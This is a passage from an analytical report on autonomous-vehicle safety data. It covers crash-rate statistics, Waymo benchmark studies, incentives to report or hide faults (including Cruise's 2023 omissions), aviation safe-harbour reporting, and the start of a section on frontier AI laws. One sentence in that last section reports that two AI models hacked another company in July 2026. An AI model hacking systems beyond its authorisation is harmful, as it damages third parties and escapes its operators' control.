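NHTSA also refused to collect mileage. It described the order as an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects, not a way to compare companies, and said it could ask for mileage during an investigation. One strange crash can justify an investigation whatever the company's crash rate, but without mileage, NHTSA can't tell from the reports when a company's crashes have stayed level while its fleet has shrunk by half. Robotaxi operators in California already report their miles to the DMV, so they could give NHTSA the same figures with little extra work. Carmakers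 whose vehicles don't record when driver assistance is on would find it harder.

These questions may come up again when NHTSA turns the order into a permanent regulation. *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, an alert from the law firm Honigman, reported that NHTSA planned to propose such a rule, at a time when the order was still due to expire in April 2026. In May 2026 NHTSA still planned to do so, and said that when it proposed the rule, the public might be able to comment on which crashes companies should have to report.

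## Which safety claims each kind of data can support

NHTSA can look for defects without collecting mileage, but people also use crash data to claim that a system has a certain crash rate or is safer than a competitor or a human driver. Most public records don't contain enough data to support those claims.

### Three claims and the data they need

One well-documented event is enough to support the claim that a system failed in a particular way. For example, the construction-zone incidents on Highway 101 showed that Waymo's June software update had failed, regardless of how many miles the rest of the fleet had driven.

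A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, such as miles driven. Data can support a claim about that rate only if the failure count is nearly complete and the miles come from the same cars, places and period as the failures.

Claiming that one system is safer than another, or than human drivers, requires two such rates that use the same definition of a failure and come from similar driving, with enough events to rule out chance. *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), reports that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3 percent higher than that of human drivers. Waymo had two crashes in 555,000 miles, and with one fewer, its rate would have been 48 percent lower than the human rate.

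### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death. Its true death rate may still be above zero, and a simple calculation gives an upper limit. If every mile carries the same small probability r of a death, independently of the other miles, the chance of n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn). The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

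e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were any higher, the fleet would have had less than a 5 percent chance of such a clean record. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that this is different from a 95 percent probability that the rate is below the limit. To calculate that probability, an assessor would also have to say how likely different rates were before the test.

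*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US traffic death rate at 1.34 per 100 million miles in 2022. A self-driving fleet would have to drive about 224 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher than that. The US rate has been between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, so the required distance ranges from 214 to 273 million miles, depending on the year used. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used the same method with a rate of 1.09 and arrived at 275 million miles.

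A safe fleet could easily fail this test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 95 percent chance of at least one death over the 224 million miles, and a fleet ten times as safe would still have a 26 percent chance. After one death, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the fleet would need about 354 million miles in total to support the same claim.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It says it doesn't publish a separate comparison of fatal crashes because it has not yet driven enough to detect a difference in the areas where it operates.

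The calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant, but companies keep updating their software and moving into new cities. Zhao and colleagues propose a way to combine road testing with other evidence. For example, an assessor might be 80 percent confident, based on earlier verification work, that a system meets its safety target. The method then makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that level of confidence. This can reduce the miles needed, but only if the assessor has good grounds for the initial confidence. The researchers also argue against basing safety decisions on a falling trend in disengagements, although they consider such trends useful for planning.

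The bound also works for units other than miles. If Waymo's cars handled 300 freeway closures without entering one, the upper bound on their failure rate would be 1 percent per closure. That bound would apply to later closures only if they resembled those 300, and any software update could change the rate.

### What 50,000 miles can rule out

California's minimum of 50,000 test miles is far too few to show that a car crashes as rarely as a human driver does. If a company completed those miles without a crash, the 95% upper limit on its crash rate would be 3/50,000, or 60 crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles in Waymo's cities, excluding freeways. A car with no crashes in the test could therefore still have a crash rate almost 15 times the human one. If the test also had no deaths, the upper limit on the car's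 death rate would be about 4,500 times the national rate.

A typical human driver would have an 82 percent chance of driving 50,000 miles without a police-reported crash, so a crash-free test of that length is weak evidence that a car is safe. It would take about 740,000 crash-free miles to show that a car crashes no more often than a human driver. In the first phase of testing, a person in the driver's seat also prevents some crashes, so those miles are even weaker evidence of how the car would perform alone.

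The test is much better at finding frequent problems. A fault that occurs once every 10,000 miles has a more than 99 percent chance of appearing at least once. If a system fails every 1,000 miles on average, the company will see about 50 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a third. The DMV therefore has good reason to ask applicants for their records of system failures and hard braking, which are more common than crashes.

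### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo has published a series of comparisons with human drivers. An early one, *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), covered 7.14 million driverless miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), the study found 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes per mile than human drivers and 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury.

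The company's later peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles through January 2025 and divided crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96 percent lower than for human drivers, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 87 to 99 percent. No crash type had a significantly higher rate than for human drivers.

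Waymo now updates the comparison on its website. The latest version covers the 271.3 million miles Waymo had driven in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by June 2026. It compares Waymo's cars with all human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas and on the same kinds of roads, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its own cars drive most.

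| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The crash counts in the table are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals come from a simple calculation that treats the human benchmark rate as exact, so they account for chance variation but not for errors in the benchmark.

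The figure for serious injuries is the most fragile. Waymo checks these crashes against police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95 to 90 percent, which is still large.

### The independent check

Teoh and colleagues tested whether Waymo's advantage held under a different method. They removed duplicates from the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024, read the description of each crash, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. Of 736 crashes across all companies, they judged 159 to be reportable or possibly reportable.

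Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. This was 68 percent lower than the human rate, with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent. The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, with an interval of 68 to 89 percent.

The results are less certain for particular cities and types of crash. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the gap might simply reflect inconsistent standards for which crashes are reportable. Waymo had only three reportable crashes with cyclists, so its rate for those crashes could be anywhere from 62 percent below the human rate to almost four times that rate.

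Waymo estimates almost the same percentage reduction in injury crashes as Teoh and colleagues, but its human benchmark is much higher, at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles compared with their 1.49. Waymo's benchmark includes an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to dense neighborhoods. Teoh and colleagues used police-reported crashes across whole urban areas, so their San Francisco figure includes Oakland.

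The estimated number of injuries prevented depends heavily on the benchmark. In September 2026 Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries, based on its estimate of 841 fewer injury crashes. Applying the rates from Teoh and colleagues to the same distance gives about 330 fewer police-reportable injury crashes, though the two totals count different kinds of crashes.

### Objections and replies

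Waymo's employees wrote the company's studies, and Waymo chooses which results to feature. In June 2025 it refocused its website on the most severe outcomes, where its advantage is largest, but it still offers figures for minor crashes as a download (Waymo, 2025). It also publishes its mileage, the federal report number of each crash and the data behind its benchmarks, so outsiders can repeat the calculations.

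Outside researchers still depend on Waymo for the mileage and the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to extract facts from the descriptions companies had filed. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the model identified only seven of these cases. Jang attributes the misses to how companies frame events. Human readers may do better than the model, but Teoh and colleagues worked from the same kind of text.

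They also found signs of police involvement in 16 percent of the crashes they judged too minor to report. If that share held for Waymo's driverless cars and all of those crashes counted as police-reported, Waymo's advantage would shrink from 68 to about 44 percent. Counting them all is harsh on Waymo, since police can attend a crash without filing a report.

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on crash descriptions. A study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, with Waymo's participation, covered 25.3 million miles. According to Waymo, the study found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall.

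Jang compared the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles from all companies were struck from behind about eight times for each time they struck the car ahead. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. This is consistent with what Teoh and colleagues found, that Waymo's vehicles rarely run into the car ahead, but the mix of crash types can't show how often a system crashes.

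Another objection is that the average human driver is a poor benchmark, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars. A Streetsblog USA headline called that bar "way too low". Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on current traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. The Swiss Re study still found reductions of 86 and 90 percent when it compared Waymo with recent car models. Being safer than today's average driver is a benefit, but it doesn't show that a robotaxi drives as well as it should.

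Waymo also drives a limited mix of roads, and Quartz (2026) reported analysts' concern that its cars stay on mapped urban ones. The benchmarks partly account for this by using the same areas and road types, but Waymo can't adjust them for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. Waymo's cities also get little snow. The comparison leaves out freeways, so it offers no evidence against the DMV's finding that Waymo's freeway driving was an imminent hazard, and Waymo could be much safer than human drivers on city streets but still dangerous in freeway construction zones.

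Human drivers also fail to report many crashes. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, its reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The correction is a national average, so it may be wrong for particular cities. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

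Finally, robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, so fewer people can get hurt. About half of the driverless Waymo cars in the reportable crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied were empty. Jang estimates that empty vehicles explain about 42 percent of the gap between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that cause an injury. Waymo has a strong reply. It points out that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes, and empty cars can't explain that drop because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

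Taken together, the evidence strongly supports the claim that Waymo's driverless cars have had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on surface streets in these cities. It doesn't extend to other companies. The data cover several years of software versions, so they can't show whether the newest version is better or worse than the one before it.

### A checklist for mileage studies

Researchers from Waymo, IIHS and other organizations published the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist in 2025 to make such studies more reliable. The checklist asks researchers to align the crashes and miles on both sides of a comparison, and to account for geography, road type and operating conditions. One of its main recommendations is to reconcile the different rules for reporting crashes.

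It also recommends reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate, but going from 750,000 to a million, also a gain of 250,000, cuts it by only a quarter.

A related mistake is to compare a rate of crashed vehicles with a rate of crashes. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company's rate counts its own vehicles, so 3.3 is the fairer national comparison. Using 1.9 would make a fleet with an average record look 74 percent worse than human drivers.

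### Four mismatches

Lin and colleagues sort the problems with such data into four mismatches. A construct mismatch occurs when the counted event is a poor measure of safety. An exposure mismatch occurs when the count lacks a suitable denominator. A domain mismatch occurs when someone applies a result to different roads or conditions. A capture mismatch occurs when differences in how companies detect, define or disclose events look like differences in safety. Lin and colleagues connect capture mismatches to governance, because the company with the best access to the evidence also has an interest in the result.

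| Mismatch | Disengagement counts | Federal crash reports | Mileage studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | Serious: a precaution can count as much as a near-crash | Moderate: crashes are real harm, but dangerous driving without a crash is missing | Small for injury crashes, but deaths are too rare to compare |
| Exposure | Moderate: the reports give test miles, but not by road type | Serious: the reports give no mileage | Small if the company publishes its miles |
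| Domain | Serious: companies test on different roads | Serious: the reports mix cities and services | Moderate: studies match areas and road types, but not time of day |
| Capture | Serious: companies decide which takeovers safety required | Serious for driver assistance, smaller for robotaxis | Moderate: company and police reports have different gaps |

A rate of incidents per mile is unreliable if the incidents and miles come from different places. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculated 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, compared with a national rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. These rates aren't comparable, because the incidents came from several jurisdictions and included near misses and software anomalies, while the miles came only from California. The study warns readers about these differences.

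Lin and colleagues recommend deciding on the claim before choosing the data. A regulator that wants to compare robotaxi companies would then specify which crashes, miles and conditions it needs data on before the companies launch, because that data may be impossible to recover later.

### One report rarely serves both purposes

To spot a new kind of failure, a regulator needs detailed reports quickly, with a low threshold for reporting, even if some facts are still uncertain. To compare companies, it needs complete counts, fixed definitions and mileage. Requirements that help with one task can make the other harder.

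For example, in 2025 NHTSA changed the federal crash order to drop many collisions with damage below $1,000, which made the data more like police records. Teoh and colleagues welcomed the change because they had judged 78 percent of the earlier crashes too minor for a comparison with human drivers. But it also made faults like Cruise's harder to spot.

NHTSA could avoid part of this tradeoff by collecting reports of minor crashes and marking those that meet a police-style threshold. Teoh and colleagues also want companies to report damage in standard codes, injuries on the scale that police use, and monthly mileage by location and type of operation. Researchers could then compare companies without reading every description, and NHTSA's investigators could still search the descriptions for new faults. Companies would have more to report, and NHTSA would have to give up its position that the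 order is only an early-warning system.

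## When a company gains by reporting a problem, and when by not finding it

Most safety data come from the companies they describe, so the quality of the data depends on what a company gains or loses by telling the truth. A reporting duty is incentive-compatible if a company does better by finding problems and reporting them truthfully than by missing or hiding them. Penalties for hiding problems are only a partial solution, because a company can also avoid having anything to report by not looking for problems.

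### When hiding a fault pays

Suppose a company finds a fault in its cars. Reporting it costs L, which includes the recall, the bad publicity and the business it loses while the cars are off the road. If the company hides the fault, outsiders discover it with probability q. The company then pays L anyway, plus a penalty F for hiding it. Hiding the fault therefore costs q(L + F) on average, and reporting is cheaper if

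L < q(L + F), which means F > L(1 − q)/q

In a hypothetical case, reporting a problem costs a company $10 million, and a company that is caught not reporting it pays that amount plus a penalty. For reporting to be cheaper on average, the penalty has to exceed $40 million if the chance of discovery is 20 percent, and $10 million if the chance is 50 percent. If the chance is only 5 percent, the penalty has to exceed $190 million, which is more than the $139 million maximum for violating the federal crash reporting order.

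This calculation assumes that the company cares only about average costs and knows its chance of being caught. A manager who expects to leave before anyone finds a fault may hide it even if the penalty is high enough to make reporting cheaper for the company. Companies that depend on public trust may also report faults that the penalty alone would not lead them to report.

### When not looking pays

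A company has to find a fault before it can report or hide it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the same company thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its software mishandles construction zones. A $0.5 million test would settle the question. An unfixed fault would cost the company an average of $6 million in crashes and lawsuits. If the test finds the fault, the company can fix it cheaply, but it also has to decide whether to report it.

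| | Penalty of $10 million | Penalty of $50 million | Penalty of $50 million, but reporting costs only $4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of hiding a known fault | $4 million | $12 million | $12 million |
| Cost of reporting it | $10 million | $10 million | $4 million |
| Average cost of testing and then taking the cheaper option | $1.7 million | $3.5 million | $1.7 million |
| Average cost of not testing | $1.8 million | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |
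| What the company does | Tests, and fixes any fault without reporting it | Does not test | Tests, and reports and fixes any fault |

With the low penalty, the company fixes the fault, but the regulator learns nothing. The higher penalty would make the company report a fault it knew about, so it avoids finding out, and the fault stays in its cars. The company both tests and reports only in the last column, because reporting has become cheaper.

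### Mandatory and voluntary disclosure

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, examine the same problem for companies that sell to consumers. In their model, no company knows at first how much harm its product causes, but each can find out at a cost that varies between companies. A company that finds out can prove the result to buyers. Buyers know how harm varies across products, but not how harmful a particular product is or whether its maker has checked.

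Under mandatory disclosure, a company must publish whatever it learns. The model assumes that the state can at least sometimes find out what a company knows. Under voluntary disclosure, a company publishes good news and withholds bad news. Buyers suspect silent companies, but some of those companies are silent only because they never checked. This prevents the chain reaction Grossman and Milgrom described, in which every company except the worst ends up disclosing.

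An invented example shows why companies test more when disclosure is voluntary. Half of all products cause $2 of harm per unit and half cause $8. Half of the companies have tested their products. A company loses $1 of profit per unit for every $1 of harm buyers expect.

- **Voluntary disclosure:** The companies with good results publish them. The silent companies are those that didn't test, whose products cause $5 of harm on average, and those with bad results, whose products cause $8. There are twice as many of the former, so buyers expect $6 of harm from any silent company. A company that tests has an even chance of being seen as a $2 company or a $6 company, or $4 on average. A company that doesn't test is seen as a $6 company, so testing is worth $2 per unit.
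- **Mandatory disclosure:** A company that tests has an even chance of being seen as a $2 company or an $8 company, or $5 on average. Buyers also expect $5 from a company that doesn't test, because they know it isn't hiding anything. Testing is worth nothing.

In the full model, testing is still worth something to the company under mandatory disclosure, because it can adjust its price to what it learns, but always less than under voluntary disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society. Buyers learn about bad results only if disclosure is mandatory, but more companies test when it is voluntary, so buyers then get more good news. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which effect is larger.

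The result holds if companies are not liable for harm, or are liable only when careless. If a company must compensate every victim regardless of fault, buyers no longer need to worry about the risk, and the two disclosure rules have the same effect.

The argument applies only partly to robotaxis. In the model, information helps people decide what to buy, but it doesn't help the company fix its product or the regulator order a recall. Those uses make bad news more valuable than it is in the model, and voluntary disclosure hides it. The people at risk also include pedestrians, who aren't customers. The model is therefore a weak argument against mandatory crash reports, especially since a company can learn about a crash that the police attend without running a test. It is more useful as a warning about rules that make companies report the results of tests they are free not to run.

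### A duty to test

Polinsky and Shavell note that mandatory disclosure would clearly be better if the government could perfectly control how much companies test, because it could then no longer discourage testing. The company in the construction-zone example would have to spend the $0.5 million, and a large enough penalty would then make it report what it found.

Regulators can require only the tests they think of. American bicycle makers have to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and they don't have to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers have to test how a mattress withstands a flame for 30 minutes, but not how toxic the smoke is. Similarly, a company can meet California's 50,000-mile minimum without driving near many construction zones.

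A regulator can also require companies to look for problems in data they already have. Consumer Reports has proposed such a duty for carmakers that can monitor their cars.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in downtown San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran her over and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the car began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 mph.

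Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what the company had told the authorities. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents for its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. An engineer described the dragging in an internal message at 3:45 a.m. More than 100 employees knew about it before Cruise began briefing officials that morning.

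| Audience | What Cruise showed or offered on October 3 | What Cruise said about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | A video that ended before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian | Nothing |
| Mayor's office | The full 45-second video, with connection problems | Nothing |
| NHTSA | The full video, but playback stopped at the impact; Cruise sent a copy that afternoon | Nothing in the meeting or in its first two written reports |
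| California DMV | Disputed: most Cruise staff recalled the full video, while the DMV recalled footage that ended when the car first stopped | Nothing |
| CPUC | Disputed: Cruise's employee said he had offered the video by phone, but the CPUC's analyst denied it | Nothing |
| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, several times, without connection problems | Confirmed that the car had moved with her underneath, after officials asked |

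Cruise planned to let the video "speak for itself" and to answer any questions. When the video failed, nobody described the missing part. One employee later recalled a colleague saying after the DMV meeting that "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask."

Connection problems could not explain why Cruise's first two written federal reports omitted the dragging. The federal form asked for a description of what happened before, during and after the crash. Cruise left the reports mainly to a paralegal, who told investigators he didn't know about the dragging when he filed the first one. In the second, about a week later, Cruise said there were no updates. On November 3, after General Motors urged it to, Cruise added that the car had pulled the pedestrian forward. It filed no written crash report with the DMV because it believed that only companies operating under testing permits had to.

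### What the omissions cost

The California DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, effective immediately and with no set end date, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Its *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that it suspended the deployment permit because it considered the cars unsafe and found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

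Three fines followed in 2024:

- The CPUC imposed $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information. This was the maximum, according to Claims Journal (2024).
- NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed in September, imposed $1.5 million. Cruise also had to report its mileage by zip code, software updates and known traffic violations every 90 days.
- In November, Cruise agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine for giving NHTSA a false record. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years on condition that Cruise kept to the agreement.

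Cruise also recalled the software in its 950 cars, cut 24 percent of its staff and parted with 11 employees involved in the briefings. It never got its driverless permits back. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed (*GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles*, 2024). The crash probably contributed to that decision, but it was not the only reason.

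### Does the model explain Cruise?

The three fines add up to about $2.1 million. If reporting the dragging honestly would have cost Cruise $10 million, and being caught hiding it would have cost that $10 million plus the fines, then hiding it would have had the higher expected cost only if the chance of discovery was above about 83 percent. The real penalty was larger, because the DMV partly based its suspension on the misrepresentation. But the DMV also considered the cars unsafe, so it might have suspended the permit even if Cruise had explained everything on the first morning. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the loss Cruise could have avoided by being honest.

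The DMV was almost certain to find out about the full video, because Cruise gave it to NHTSA the day after the crash and showed it to city officials who talk to the DMV. A company calculating its odds would probably not have hidden from one agency what it was showing another. Quinn Emanuel made a similar argument when it found no proof that Cruise's employees had meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an obsession with correcting news stories that said the Cruise car had caused the first collision.

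Cruise and General Motors were paying the law firm that made that finding, and the firm interviewed no regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge that included intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" the federal investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2024). The admission was part of a deal that let Cruise avoid prosecution, so it doesn't settle what individual employees were thinking.

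Either way, the case shows a weakness in the model, which treats a company as one person making one decision. An employee in a briefing may care more about getting through an awkward meeting than about a fine the company might pay a year later. Higher fines won't influence that employee unless the company passes the incentive on, for example by making a senior executive check and sign each serious crash report.

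### Pony.ai lost its permit too

Pony.ai reported its October 2021 crash and fixed the faulty code immediately, but the DMV still took away its driverless permit. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV let Pony.ai drive again by late 2022, but only with a safety driver. The DMV suspended the company a second time over a problem with its test drivers. Pony.ai has since moved its operations out of California.

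In the model's terms, Pony.ai incurred L, which was high, and Cruise incurred both L and F. The immediate sanction was the same, as each company lost its driverless permit. The cases differ too much to prove that honesty gains a company little, since Cruise's car seriously injured someone and Pony.ai's hit a sign, but a company comparing them might still draw that conclusion.

The DMV also had a good reason to stop Pony.ai's cars, because a car that crashes after a software fault shouldn't drive again until someone has checked the repair. But a regulator can lift a safety restriction once the company proves its repair works, and reserve longer sanctions for companies that hid something. The DMV's new power to restrict part of a service should make that easier.

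### Larger penalties

Raising the fine, F, is the simplest remedy, and the CPUC's maximum of $7,500 a day is too low for a company of Cruise's size. But a daily fine does give a company a reason to correct an incomplete report quickly.

Very large penalties have drawbacks. A startup can't pay more than it has, so a $100 million fine may deter it no more than a smaller fine that would still bankrupt it. Companies may also flood a regulator with trivial reports to protect themselves. A penalty for hiding known faults also does nothing about faults the company never looked for. In the construction-zone example, the company would refuse to run the test under either a $50 million or a $500 million penalty.

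### Independent detection

If outsiders are more likely to discover a hidden fault, a smaller penalty is enough. In the first example, raising the chance of discovery from 20 to 50 percent cuts the necessary penalty from $40 million to $10 million. Outside detection can also make testing worthwhile. If outside detection doubled the average cost of leaving the construction-zone fault in the cars, from $6 million to $12 million, not testing would cost the company $3.6 million, slightly more than testing and reporting.

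Robotaxis are fairly easy to watch because they drive in public. When NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2023 into how Cruise's vehicles behaved around pedestrians, it cited four incidents. Cruise had reported two of them, and NHTSA knew about the other two only from social media. California's new police notices also make incidents harder to hide, because a company that doesn't forward a notice to the DMV knows that the officer could reveal it.

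Audits can catch omissions that no outsider noticed. After the October 2023 crash, when it was already in trouble, Cruise reviewed all its earlier federal crash reports and found four more that lacked necessary details about its driving system, though those crashes were minor. A regulator could find such gaps earlier by checking a random sample of every company's reports against vehicle logs.

Employees are the best-informed witnesses to a company's safety problems. A secret that more than 100 people know is hard to keep if any of them can safely go to the regulator, and some new AI laws protect staff who do. Federal law already lets NHTSA pay whistleblowers at vehicle companies between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties it collects, if these exceed $1 million. In 2021 it paid more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer who had reported that the company was too slow to recall faulty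 engines. For Cruise's $1.5 million penalty, a whistleblower could have received at most $450,000, which might not make up for a lost career.

### What aviation offers people who report mistakes

The other way to encourage reporting is to make it less risky. A safe harbour protects whoever reports a problem from some of the penalties the report could bring. A government can also send the reports to a body that has no power to punish anyone. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System does both.

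In the fall of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a voluntary reporting program in 1975. But the FAA can suspend pilots' licenses, which gave pilots a reason not to report their own mistakes to it. NASA, which has no such power, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file them. NASA's analysts may call the person who filed a report for more details. They then remove the identifying information and send back a dated slip as proof of filing.

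The FAA may not use these reports to punish the people who file them. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person meets four conditions:

- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
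- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

NASA has received more than two million reports and now gets roughly 100,000 in a typical year. Its analysts alert the FAA, airports and manufacturers to urgent hazards. Researchers also use the reports. In 1981, Charles Billings and Ewen Cheaney found that more than 70 percent of 28,000 reports involved problems with passing on information, mostly in speech.

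Nobody knows how many crashes the system has prevented. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but better cockpit warnings, training and aircraft all contributed. The best evidence of the system's value is that people keep using it and that it reveals hazards that crash investigators would miss because no crash occurred.

The reports are a poor measure of how common a problem is. They are voluntary, and NASA doesn't verify most of them. The waiver also skews what people report. It gives pilots a strong reason to file when they know air traffic control has recorded them straying from an assigned altitude, but filing brings no legal protection for a mistake nobody noticed, because the FAA has nothing to punish. NASA therefore warns users that the number of reports of an event shows only the minimum number of times it happened.

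### Applying this to companies

Cruise could not have used these protections for the October 2023 crash, because they exclude accidents. They would better suit near misses, such as a robotaxi that drives into a closed lane and leaves without hitting anyone. California's routine reports can miss such events, and a company now has little reason to disclose them voluntarily.

Removing names from incident reports would protect a robotaxi company less than it protects a pilot. Thousands of pilots fly similar routes, but anyone reading about a driverless car on a San Francisco freeway could guess which company it belonged to. Companies would therefore need a legal rule against using their reports to fine them.

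Separating learning from punishment also has a drawback. NASA can warn people about a hazard, but it can't order anyone to fix it. When Cruise's cars braked too hard, NHTSA had both the company's records and the authority to act on them, so it was able to secure a recall. A separate body for robotaxis would therefore have to pass urgent dangers on to the regulator, which could restrict the cars until the company had fixed them but could not fine the company for what it had reported.

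### The risk of buying forgiveness

Critics of leniency worry that a company will break the rules, confess, and carry on as before. Something like this happened under a separate FAA program that lets airlines avoid fines by disclosing and correcting their own violations. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 planes without required inspections for cracks in the fuselage. It then kept flying them for several more days, and an FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure anyway. Two FAA inspectors brought the case to Congress, and in 2009 Southwest agreed to pay $7.5 million.

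The program's rules should have prevented this, because they required the airline to stop the violation immediately. A safe harbour can exclude deliberate or repeated breaches and uncorrected faults, but someone has to enforce those exclusions. At Southwest, the supervisor had become too close to the airline, and it took whistleblowers to expose the problem.

If a regulator applying the rule on repeated breaches counts voluntary reports against a company, the companies that look hardest for problems will lose their protection first. Under the aviation waiver, the FAA avoids this by counting only earlier violations it has formally established, not the reports a person has filed. For a company, the regulator could also ask whether the company fixed the last fault of the same kind.

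A company can also get credit for cooperating after an investigation has begun. Prosecutors cited Cruise's cooperation when they agreed to defer its case. Cruise had investigated itself, published the results and shared privileged documents, but only after learning that the government was investigating. The NHTSA settlement also released Cruise from civil penalties over every crash report it had filed up to then, including any whose flaws it had not disclosed. Such deals can produce useful evidence after a company has been caught. But if the terms are nearly as generous as those for a company that comes forward first, companies have less reason to report a problem before anyone finds out.

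## What frontier AI laws make developers write down and report

Developers of frontier AI models used to decide for themselves what to publish about their safety tests and whether to tell anyone when a model misbehaved. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require them to write down how they manage the most serious risks, to summarize their assessments and to report certain incidents. The California and New York laws let developers choose their tests. They also define incidents so narrowly that California's law did not require a report when two of OpenAI's models hacked another company in July 2026.

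### Which rules are in force

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed one version in December 2025 and a final version, closer to California's law, in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

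The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could only enforce them from August 2, 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

The US government has opposed state rules on frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The Justice Department has a task force that targets AI laws, including California's, but SB 53 was still law in mid-November 2026, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

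### The duties side by side

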